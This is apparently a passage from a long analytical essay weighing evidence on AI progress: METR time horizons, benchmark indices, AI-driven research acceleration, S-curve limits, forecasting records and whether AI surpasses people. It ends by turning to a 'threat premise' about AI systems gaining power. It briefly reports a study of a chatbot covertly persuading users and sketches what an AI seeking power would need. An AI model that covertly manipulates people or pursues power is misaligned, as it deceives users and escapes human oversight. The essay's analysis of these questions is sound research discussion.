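METR's first chart showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The new estimates barely changed the long-run trend but made the recent trend steeper.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
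| From 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The choice of tasks accounts for some of this. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

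By early 2026, METR had few hard tasks left that the best models failed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, reports in her blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR estimated the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving too few failures to determine where its success rate falls to one half. The full set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

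METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks to its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports results from the expanded set. The exponential trend continued, though models did worse on work that required judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months and the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as about one working week.

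### An extrapolation and what happened next

A horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every d months will be 12 × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it will reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, in February 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 40 hours, or one working week, by the same date.

METR's November update came nine months into that year. By then, 12 hours would have grown to 68 at the fast rate (doubling every 3.6 months) or 29 at the slow rate (doubling every seven months). METR measured about 40 hours. On these two points alone, the doubling time would be 5.2 months, but the models METR tested were already out when it published, which favours the fast rate. Growth from 12 to 40 hours takes a little over six months at the fast rate and a year at the slow rate.

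This is a weak test. If the true starting point was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was about three months, but if it was 66 hours, horizons shrank. METR also added tasks between the two measurements. A trend line fitted to many models is much better evidence of the growth rate than a comparison of any two.

The calculation assumes that whatever produced the past doublings will continue at the same rate. It also assumes that human working time remains a sensible measure of very long tasks, which Cotra doubts. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a project that takes years consists mostly of tasks that take weeks. If every big project could be divided this way, AI systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, and a horizon of a thousand hours would mean little. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because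 dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

### Is the exponential real?

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. An error that halves the estimated length of every task also halves every horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the error grew with task length, as it might if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler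 lacked the data to check whether this happened.

Other critics object to the curve or the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four. The logistic curve, which put the model's horizon at 59 minutes, fits this pattern badly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to contrived tasks and to a small, unrepresentative sample of people. METR has been fairly open about such weaknesses. In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors wrote in a post published by METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the estimates. METR (2026) also explained a correction to the fitting procedure two months later, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. These are good reasons to distrust a headline figure such as "59 minutes", but none of them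 eliminates the trend since 2019.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so much of the growth between them was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. Growth since then has been in the range where difficulty rises with length.

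*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes the doubt further by arguing that capability has no scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, progress can't be called exponential. This objection seriously weakens the strong form of the progress premise, which is a claim about rates. The weak form requires only that models can be ranked, and hardly anyone disputes that the models of 2026 are better than those of 2023.

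### Evidence from other measures

Time horizons come from one organisation's tasks, so it matters whether other measures agree. Most benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, are useful only briefly, because early models all score near zero and a few years later the best models all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between the two. Benchmarks can be compared if some of the same models have taken them, much as an exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers if enough pupils sat both.

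The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so a model that scores 174 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 87, but a change in the annual gain can still show a change of pace. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration around the time in 2024 when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

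Computing power, one of the main inputs to AI progress, is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Capabilities improved faster even as growth in chip sales slowed, so more chips can't fully explain the improvement. Developers also found better methods and moved more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

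Costs are also falling quickly. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year on average. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. So even if the best system stopped improving, the systems that ordinary companies can afford to run all day would keep getting better for some time.

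### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The strongest form of the progress premise depends on feedback, in which better AI does more of the work of improving AI. Until late 2026, the public evidence came mostly from AI companies' own counts of activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day by mid-2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall progress would probably be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest.

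The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details and main numbers. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

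METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. They have to rely on METR's judgment, which is some evidence because METR is a careful evaluator, and on a graph that is consistent with several explanations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that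 one large jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the acceleration is also harder to see without the unreleased models.

If the doubling is real and AI caused it, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add. If computing power grows at rate c and efficiency at rate s, the total grows at c + s. To double that total while c stays the same, efficiency has to grow at c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. That is three times the old rate if the two used to contribute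 equally, and 2.5 times if efficiency contributed twice as much as computing power.

Developing better methods in turn takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Because the easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, Cotra's guess rises to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold.

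The agreement between the estimates of ten and twelve is suggestive, but the estimate of ten depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour had a weight of one third instead of one half, the labour required would grow with the cube of the speedup instead of the square, so the same doubling or tripling would take 8 to 27 times the labour. Someone who doubts that researchers became ten times faster could also conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

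Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that this extrapolation combines. He thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon do all of the work of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then speed up by itself. For that to happen, more capable models must supply more research labour, that labour must yield more discoveries even with limited computing power, and those discoveries must improve capability enough to start the next round faster. METR's finding rules out the view that a shortage of experiments would prevent any large speedup, but it doesn't rule out a shortage later on, when AI researchers are plentiful and computing power limits progress.

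### What could slow it down

The limits on computing power, energy and money are connected. Companies need revenue or investors to buy chips, and data centres need power plants and grid connections that often take years to build. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the leading AI companies' revenue growth (excluding Google's Gemini) at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration is partly due to Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose even though neither company's did.

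Growth this fast can't last for many years. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue grew tenfold a year, its revenue would exceed the present annual output of the world economy in less than four years. Well before that, AI would have to be worth its cost across most of the economy, or spending on it would level off. If investors lose patience, it could level off much sooner.

Data could also become scarce. The supply of good human writing is finite, and reinforcement learning needs tasks with a way to tell success from failure. A program can check code or a proof in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Computing power also limits how fast reinforcement learning can grow. While it used only a small part of the training budget, companies could increase it many times over by moving computing power from elsewhere. Once it uses much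 of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

Finally, people could decide to slow down. OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it also says that rapid self-improvement by AI isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. If one company paused, its competitors could continue, but a binding agreement among all of them, or among governments, could stop the trend within months. Charts of past progress can't show whether that will happen.

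### Where does an S-curve bend?

Sceptics often reply to these charts that no exponential lasts for ever. Bacteria in a dish double until they run out of food, and a technology's growth usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. Alexander accepts this but argues that we don't know where the curve will flatten. It might flatten next year at the present level, or after another ten doublings.

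The mathematics largely supports him. On the standard S-curve, the logistic, a quantity y with ceiling K grows at the rate r(1 − y/K). When y is 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than a pure exponential, and when y is 0.1% of the ceiling, it is 0.1% slower. Nobody could distinguish these two cases in data whose doubling time is uncertain by a fifth or more, even though one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. METR doesn't fit S-curves to time horizons for much the same reason. It has seen no slowdown, and with data from only the left side of the curve, tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

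Under the same formula, growth at a tenth of the ceiling still runs at 90% of its full rate. With an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, the rate falls to 50% less than a year later. Growth on an S-curve therefore slows with little warning, so the absence of a slowdown in November 2026 is weak evidence about growth in 2028.

Someone who knows only how long a trend has lasted can estimate how long it will continue with a rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If the present is a random moment in the life of something that has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is T/(T + x). For a seven-year trend, this gives 88% for one more year, 58% for five and 50% for seven. The rule is crude, and people chose to look at this trend because it was striking, so the present may not be a random moment in its life. Still, the rule avoids the common mistakes of assuming that a trend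 must end soon because trends do end, or that the end must be far away because nobody can see it.

A technology's overall progress can also be a series of S-curves, with a new method taking over as an old one flattens. The reasoning models of 2024 are an example. Whether another method will be ready when gains from reinforcement learning flatten depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. The chance of making them in time depends partly on how many researchers are looking and how much AI helps them.

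### The record of forecasts

Some well-known forecasts far underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One such miss could be bad luck, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen.

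Pinker's scepticism about AI also led him to expect too little from it. In a February 2023 interview with the *Harvard Gazette*, he described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It answered that nobody had specified this. Pinker said this was because it had never been trained on a text that spelled the point out. He reported the chatbot's behaviour fairly, but his explanation suggested a lasting limit, and newer models soon answered such questions easily.

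Cotra's record is more instructive because she gave numbers and published her mistakes. On January 14, 2026, she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's figure in November was about one working week, near the top of her original range and well below her revised guess, with a month of the year left. She was right that her first forecast was too low, but she seems to have overcorrected.

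Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which didn't happen across the industry. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two. "AI 2027" had predicted a score of 85% on a well-known coding benchmark by the end of that month, but a commenter in tdo's thread noted that the best score was about 75%. Some later forecasts underestimated progress instead. Greenblatt, who had been too open to fast progress in 2025, expected AI to speed up research in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Mowshowitz now considers events several months ahead of "AI 2027".

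Naam (2026) disputes that reading in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than "AI 2027" or an extension of METR's trend implies. If he is right, AI systems' test scores are now improving faster than their performance on real work.

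The errors on both sides are a good reason to distrust confident dates. But people who doubted that something would happen at all have done worse in the past few years than those whose forecasts were too fast, who were usually wrong about how soon it would happen. Extending the measured trend has been more accurate than most people's judgement about when to depart from it.

### How strong is the premise?

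The weak form of the claim, that AI systems will keep getting more capable at some pace, exponential or not, is about as safe as a forecast about technology can be. METR's analysis of Anthropic includes models that outperform the public ones, so some of the next improvements exist but have not been released. Costs are falling, chip production is still growing, and several companies in more than one country are competing. The weak form would prove false over the next few years only if research and deployment stopped almost immediately around the world.

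The strong form combines a short-term claim with a long-term one, and the short-term claim is much better supported. On tasks that a computer can check, growth is more likely than not to continue at roughly the recent pace for another year or two. The trend has lasted seven years, has held across different methods, tasks and analysts, and so far shows no sign of slowing. Confidence should fall quickly after that, because revenue and reinforcement learning can't keep growing at recent rates for long, and progress that followed an S-curve would slow with little warning.

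Self-reinforcing acceleration has much less support. The evidence is one year of data from one company, with a plausible range that starts at 1.1 and most of the best material redacted. That is enough to take the possibility seriously, and more than anyone had a year earlier. But a single doubling of speed would also occur if AI gave research one large boost and further gains had to wait for more computers. Two or three more years of data would distinguish these explanations, provided that the companies let outsiders see it.

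## Will they surpass people, or is there a limit near the human level?

Continued progress alone wouldn't guarantee that AI surpasses people, but there is now some direct evidence that it can. AI has already passed the best people on several measures, while on others it is roughly level with them or clearly behind.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

The most striking results are in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification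 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, and ran several independent checkers on the proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

An expert and an AI system did this work together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through the problem. OpenAI's models needed less help with the 377 mathematical results that the company released in October, most of which took a single prompt. By then, AI had also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked that proof, but nobody has yet unpacked the 17 million lines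 of the claimed Riemann proof.

Codebreaking resembles mathematics in that experts can check a successful attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that was meant to withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness that experts had missed in two years of review, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

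In medicine, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) covers a study in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and the physicians could use reference materials. The system did much better, but in a hospital a generalist would refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist, so the study doesn't show that AI beats the best doctor in each field. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) used stronger opponents, comparing AI with debate champions and with professional canvassers who were asking for real donations.

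AI does less well at open-ended work. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, then checked whether the models still answered correctly on repeated tries and close variants of the questions. Most errors were in visual perception.

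Robots do manual work much better in controlled settings. Amazon's *Stow* (2025) describes a warehouse robot that places items on crowded shelves about as fast as people do. Homes are much harder. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, and the best program, by Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, earned about a quarter of the available credit. People had already completed every task by steering the same simulated robot remotely, so the difficulty was in controlling it. The program's score is a year old, and robots have probably improved since.

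| AI compared with people | Axis | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Proving theorems | A problem open since 1859 | Proved, in months of guided work |
| Ahead | Codebreaking | Two years of expert review | Key strength effectively halved, in 60 hours and for about $100,000 |
| Ahead | Diagnosis | Generalist physicians | 83% against 36% on very hard cases; 80% against 47% on typical emergency cases |
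| Ahead | Persuasion | Debate champions and canvassers | More persuasive than the champions; nearly three times as effective at raising donations |
| Level | Analysing a data centre | A contractor's work | Two Claude models reached this level |
| Level | Easy questions, one try | Questions that people find easy | 96–98% for the five best models |
| Level | Stowing warehouse items | Human speed and packing density | Matched, over more than 500,000 items |
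| Behind | Research tasks | Epoch AI's standard for its employees | No model met it on any task; Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% |
| Behind | Easy questions, consistently right | The same questions, repeated and varied | 86% on average for the five best models |
| Behind | Household tasks | People steering the same simulated robot | 26%, with credit for partial success |

In most of the areas where AI leads, someone can check the answer, for example by verifying a proof or comparing a diagnosis with the known one. This suggests that AI's strengths depend more on the kind of feedback available than on how hard people find the task.

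### Why the human level might be nothing special

MIRI's argument against a ceiling begins with the constraints on brains. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which can't widen much without making it hard to walk upright. A brain also runs on roughly 20 watts. Modern transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and a developer who wants ten times as much computing power can often connect ten times as many chips. MIRI adds that evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for intelligent minds, and that it never optimised human minds for science. People are bad at mental arithmetic, for instance, even though they have built a civilisation with the help of mathematics.

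The figure of ten million is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron does far more than a transistor, billions of neurons work at once, and brains still use much less energy for what they do. But the comparison does show that the obstacles that kept brains at their present size don't apply to machines. For AI to get stuck at the human level anyway, some unrelated obstacle would have to stop it there, which would be quite a coincidence. Alexander also sees no compelling reason why progress should level off just below human ability.

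The standard example of a system that went straight through the human range is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, had studied large numbers of human games before it beat a world champion. AlphaGo Zero knew only the rules, and it learned in a loop:

1. From the current position, the program searches through possible continuations. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
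2. The program plays a move that the search favours, and goes on like this until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to what the search chose, and its estimates closer to who actually won.
4. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the loop starts again.

AlphaGo Zero's first games consisted of random moves. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that the program played 4.9 million games in three days and had overtaken its predecessor after 36 hours. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that it then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. It continued to improve beyond the human level, matching a stronger version of AlphaGo after 21 days and surpassing every earlier version after 40. Two months after that paper, *Mastering Chess and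 Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) described a more general program that reached superhuman play within 24 hours, again from the rules alone.

This is good evidence that a learning process needn't slow down when it reaches human ability, and that it can work without human examples. People had been accumulating knowledge of Go for more than two thousand years, and the program rediscovered much of it in days. But progress from amateur level to beyond the best humans isn't always fast, even in games. A chess program was playing in amateur tournaments in 1967, but no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

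Go also differs from most of life in that the rules are completely known, both players see the whole board, and the winner can be determined at once. Hanania (2023), in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, points out that in chess the simulation is the game itself, so whatever works in practice games works in real ones. No one has a simulation like that for medicine or politics. Practice games in Go are also fast. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games had taken a day, as a quick laboratory experiment might, playing them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that the human level is no barrier where practice is fast and the score is exact, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a machine would learn without those conditions.

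### Learning from people

One reason to expect a limit at the human level in particular is that language models first learn by predicting human writing. A model that perfectly predicts what a mediocre physicist will write next produces mediocre physics. Pinker raised a version of this worry in 2022, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker wrote that Einstein thought by picturing physical situations and manipulating equations, whereas the AI of the time would have to be trained on billions of solved physics problems in the hope that it would pick up the statistical patterns.

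Pinker also doubted that larger models would avoid GPT-3's blunders. According to Alexander, GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts two there and then adds another, but GPT-4 could. So imitation didn't limit models at the level Pinker expected, though there may still be a higher limit.

Even pure imitation could produce a system that surpasses the best individual. According to a number theorist whom Torres cites, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people have mastered all of that. A system that has learned from specialists in every branch can combine more methods than any single specialist knows. Pinker himself also remarked that predicting text is not a human skill. To predict the next line in a table of experimental results, a model would need to know something about the experiment, whereas the person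 who typed the table only had to copy it.

More importantly, developers no longer rely on imitation alone. In reinforcement learning on checkable results, people supply the problem and a program that marks the model's attempts, but not the solution, so the quality of human solutions no longer sets the limit. The proof checker Lean can mark attempts at theorems, just as the rules of Go determine who won a game. It accepts any valid proof, even one that nobody understands, and there was no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy.

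This kind of training has two weaknesses. First, the model has to succeed sometimes, or training has nothing to strengthen. If one attempt in a thousand works, a developer can wait for it, but if only one in a billion does, training never gets started. Go avoids this problem because a program that plays itself always has a winner to learn from. Second, many kinds of work have no automatic checker. Developers can ask people to judge which of two research plans is better, but then the judges' ability becomes a limit. That limit is looser than it seems, since people can often recognise better work than they could produce.

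Epoch AI's results are consistent with this. On its research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. These are faults of judgement, which is hard to grade automatically. Nobody knows whether better feedback will fix them or whether a different training method is needed.

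### Waiting for experiments

In the 2022 exchange, Aaronson proposed imagining an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity about three and a half days later, because the real Einstein took about a decade to get from one to the other. Aaronson wanted an example that plainly counts as superintelligence and is possible in principle, if brains are a kind of computer. He didn't expect anyone to build AI this way.

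One of Pinker's two replies about limits was that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold increase in speed hardly helps. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of theories, searching a thousand times faster extends the search by only about ten units, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. This is correct for blind search, but Aaronson answered that it changes the example, in which the machine was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before it was sped up.

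Pinker's other reply is better. Science needs data, and particle accelerators and clinical trials produce it at a rate set by the world. Suppose that a fraction f of the time a research project takes goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, and that AI does the remaining work s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If experiments take half of a project's time, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. If they take a tenth, it becomes about ten times as fast. In his September 2026 letter, Pinker still held that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only by observing and experimenting.

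However, this limits the pace of science for people too. Human and AI biologists both have to wait for cells to grow. An AI that chooses better experiments, learns more from the results and runs hundreds of projects at once will surpass a human even though each experiment takes as long as before. Pinker's argument counts against claims that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, especially in fields such as medicine, where trials take years, but it gives no reason for AI to stop at the human level. Mathematics and much of computer security hardly need slow experiments, which is probably part of why AI went ahead there first.

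### Does more intelligence stop helping?

Hanania, a political writer, describes himself as a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low, but he raises a good objection. He thinks returns to intelligence diminish sharply for most problems, because most are either too easy or too hard. Being cleverer doesn't help someone who already understands that 5 × 5 is 25. On how to bring democracy to China, he thinks a person with an IQ of 120 will say something more sensible than a person with an IQ of 80, but he doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. He also thinks no amount of intelligence would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and take up American football in Kansas City. In his view, people overrate what intelligence can do because they notice the narrow band of problems that some humans can solve and others can't.

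The essay led to an email exchange with Pinker, in which Hanania suggested that the long argument over IQ had primed people to place animals, people and machines on a single linear scale of intelligence. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman illustrate diminishing returns with a more everyday example, trying to get a dog to give up a bone. One of their readers replied that people are clearly better at this than other dogs, since a person can distract the dog.

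At the easy end of Hanania's range, performance does have a ceiling. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and a machine that scores 100% on a test can only tie with a person who does the same. Such axes are uninteresting, but they limit the claim that "AI will surpass people on every axis" to those where people leave room for improvement.

Hanania's argument has a gap at the hard end, which is the more important one. He shows that some problems are beyond all humans and that some may be beyond anything, but he gives no reason to think these are the same problems. Until November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was among the things no human had managed. Other problems in that category will turn out to be impossible, but only an attempt or a proof of impossibility can show which.

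Hanania's best reason for pessimism about the hard problems is complexity. Doubling a party from three people to six raises the number of pairs from three to fifteen. To manipulate a country, a machine would need to model vastly more interactions, and Hanania thinks it could test the model only if it already controlled the country. But testing a model doesn't always require control. Weather forecasters test their models every day against an atmosphere they can't control, and their forecasts have improved for decades. Politics is harder to forecast, partly because it offers fewer repeated trials and people react to predictions about them, which is a reason to expect machines to have a smaller advantage there, and perhaps to gain it later.

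Persuasion is a useful test, since Hanania and Barak and Edelman would all expect intelligence to help little there. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues count against them, because they suggest that professional fundraisers were far less persuasive than it is possible to be. But the results of Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, are closer to what Hanania would predict. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. So AI can be more persuasive than the best humans and still be unable to talk people into just anything, and the size of its advantage depends on the situation.

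### Many axes, every axis, and every axis soon

AI already surpasses people in many measurable ways, which is the weak form of the superiority premise. The only reasonable dispute is about individual cases, such as how much of the Riemann proof belongs to Alpöge. Pinker's view of intelligence is compatible with this premise. He expects "just better and better gadgets", and he compared AI to aeroplanes, which can exceed a natural system while working differently. Whether many high scores make AI more capable overall is a separate question.

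A bolder claim is that AI will eventually surpass people on every measurable axis where human performance leaves room for improvement. No measurement could establish this today, so the evidence has to be indirect. Human brains and bodies are physical systems, so matter can do whatever people do, and machines aren't bound by the constraints that shaped human biology. The proposed limits on AI also give no specific reason for progress to stop at the human level. The limit from imitating people comes closest, but training on checkable results gets around it in some fields. I think the claim is very likely true if development continues, though no delay could refute it because "eventually" sets no deadline. Williams says responsible scepticism includes not assuming that human abilities have mysterious mechanisms that machines could never replicate.

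For AI to surpass people in every area within a few years, it would have to do so even where its progress is slowest. The results at the bottom of the table are therefore the most relevant, and progress in mathematics is weak evidence. A robot learning to tidy a kitchen needs practice in the physical world or a simulation good enough to replace it, and feedback on the choice of research questions is slow. AI research is getting faster, which could shorten the wait, but present evidence makes it unlikely that all these gaps will close by 2030.

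The strong form of the superiority premise requires a little less, because it covers only virtually every cognitive task, and a machine could meet it while still being clumsy at physical tasks such as handling dishes. The main remaining obstacles are visual perception, consistency and judgement on open-ended work. An average of 82% against a research group's own standard isn't obviously far from passing, and models have closed larger gaps in a year or two. But the last part of such a gap can be the slowest to close, and the strong form requires a wide margin over the best people, while Epoch AI's standard was only the work of a competent employee.

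## Does beating people on measurable tasks mean being more capable overall?

The superiority premise is about abilities that testers can score, whereas the threat premise is about a system that can get its way in an open world, where nobody gives it a well-defined problem or marks its answers. Anyone trying to gain power has to decide which problems to work on, notice when a plan is going wrong, deal with people who object, and avoid irreversible mistakes. Proving the Riemann hypothesis takes hardly any of this. High scores therefore support the threat premise only to the extent that the ability to earn them comes with these other abilities.

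### Is intelligence one quantity?

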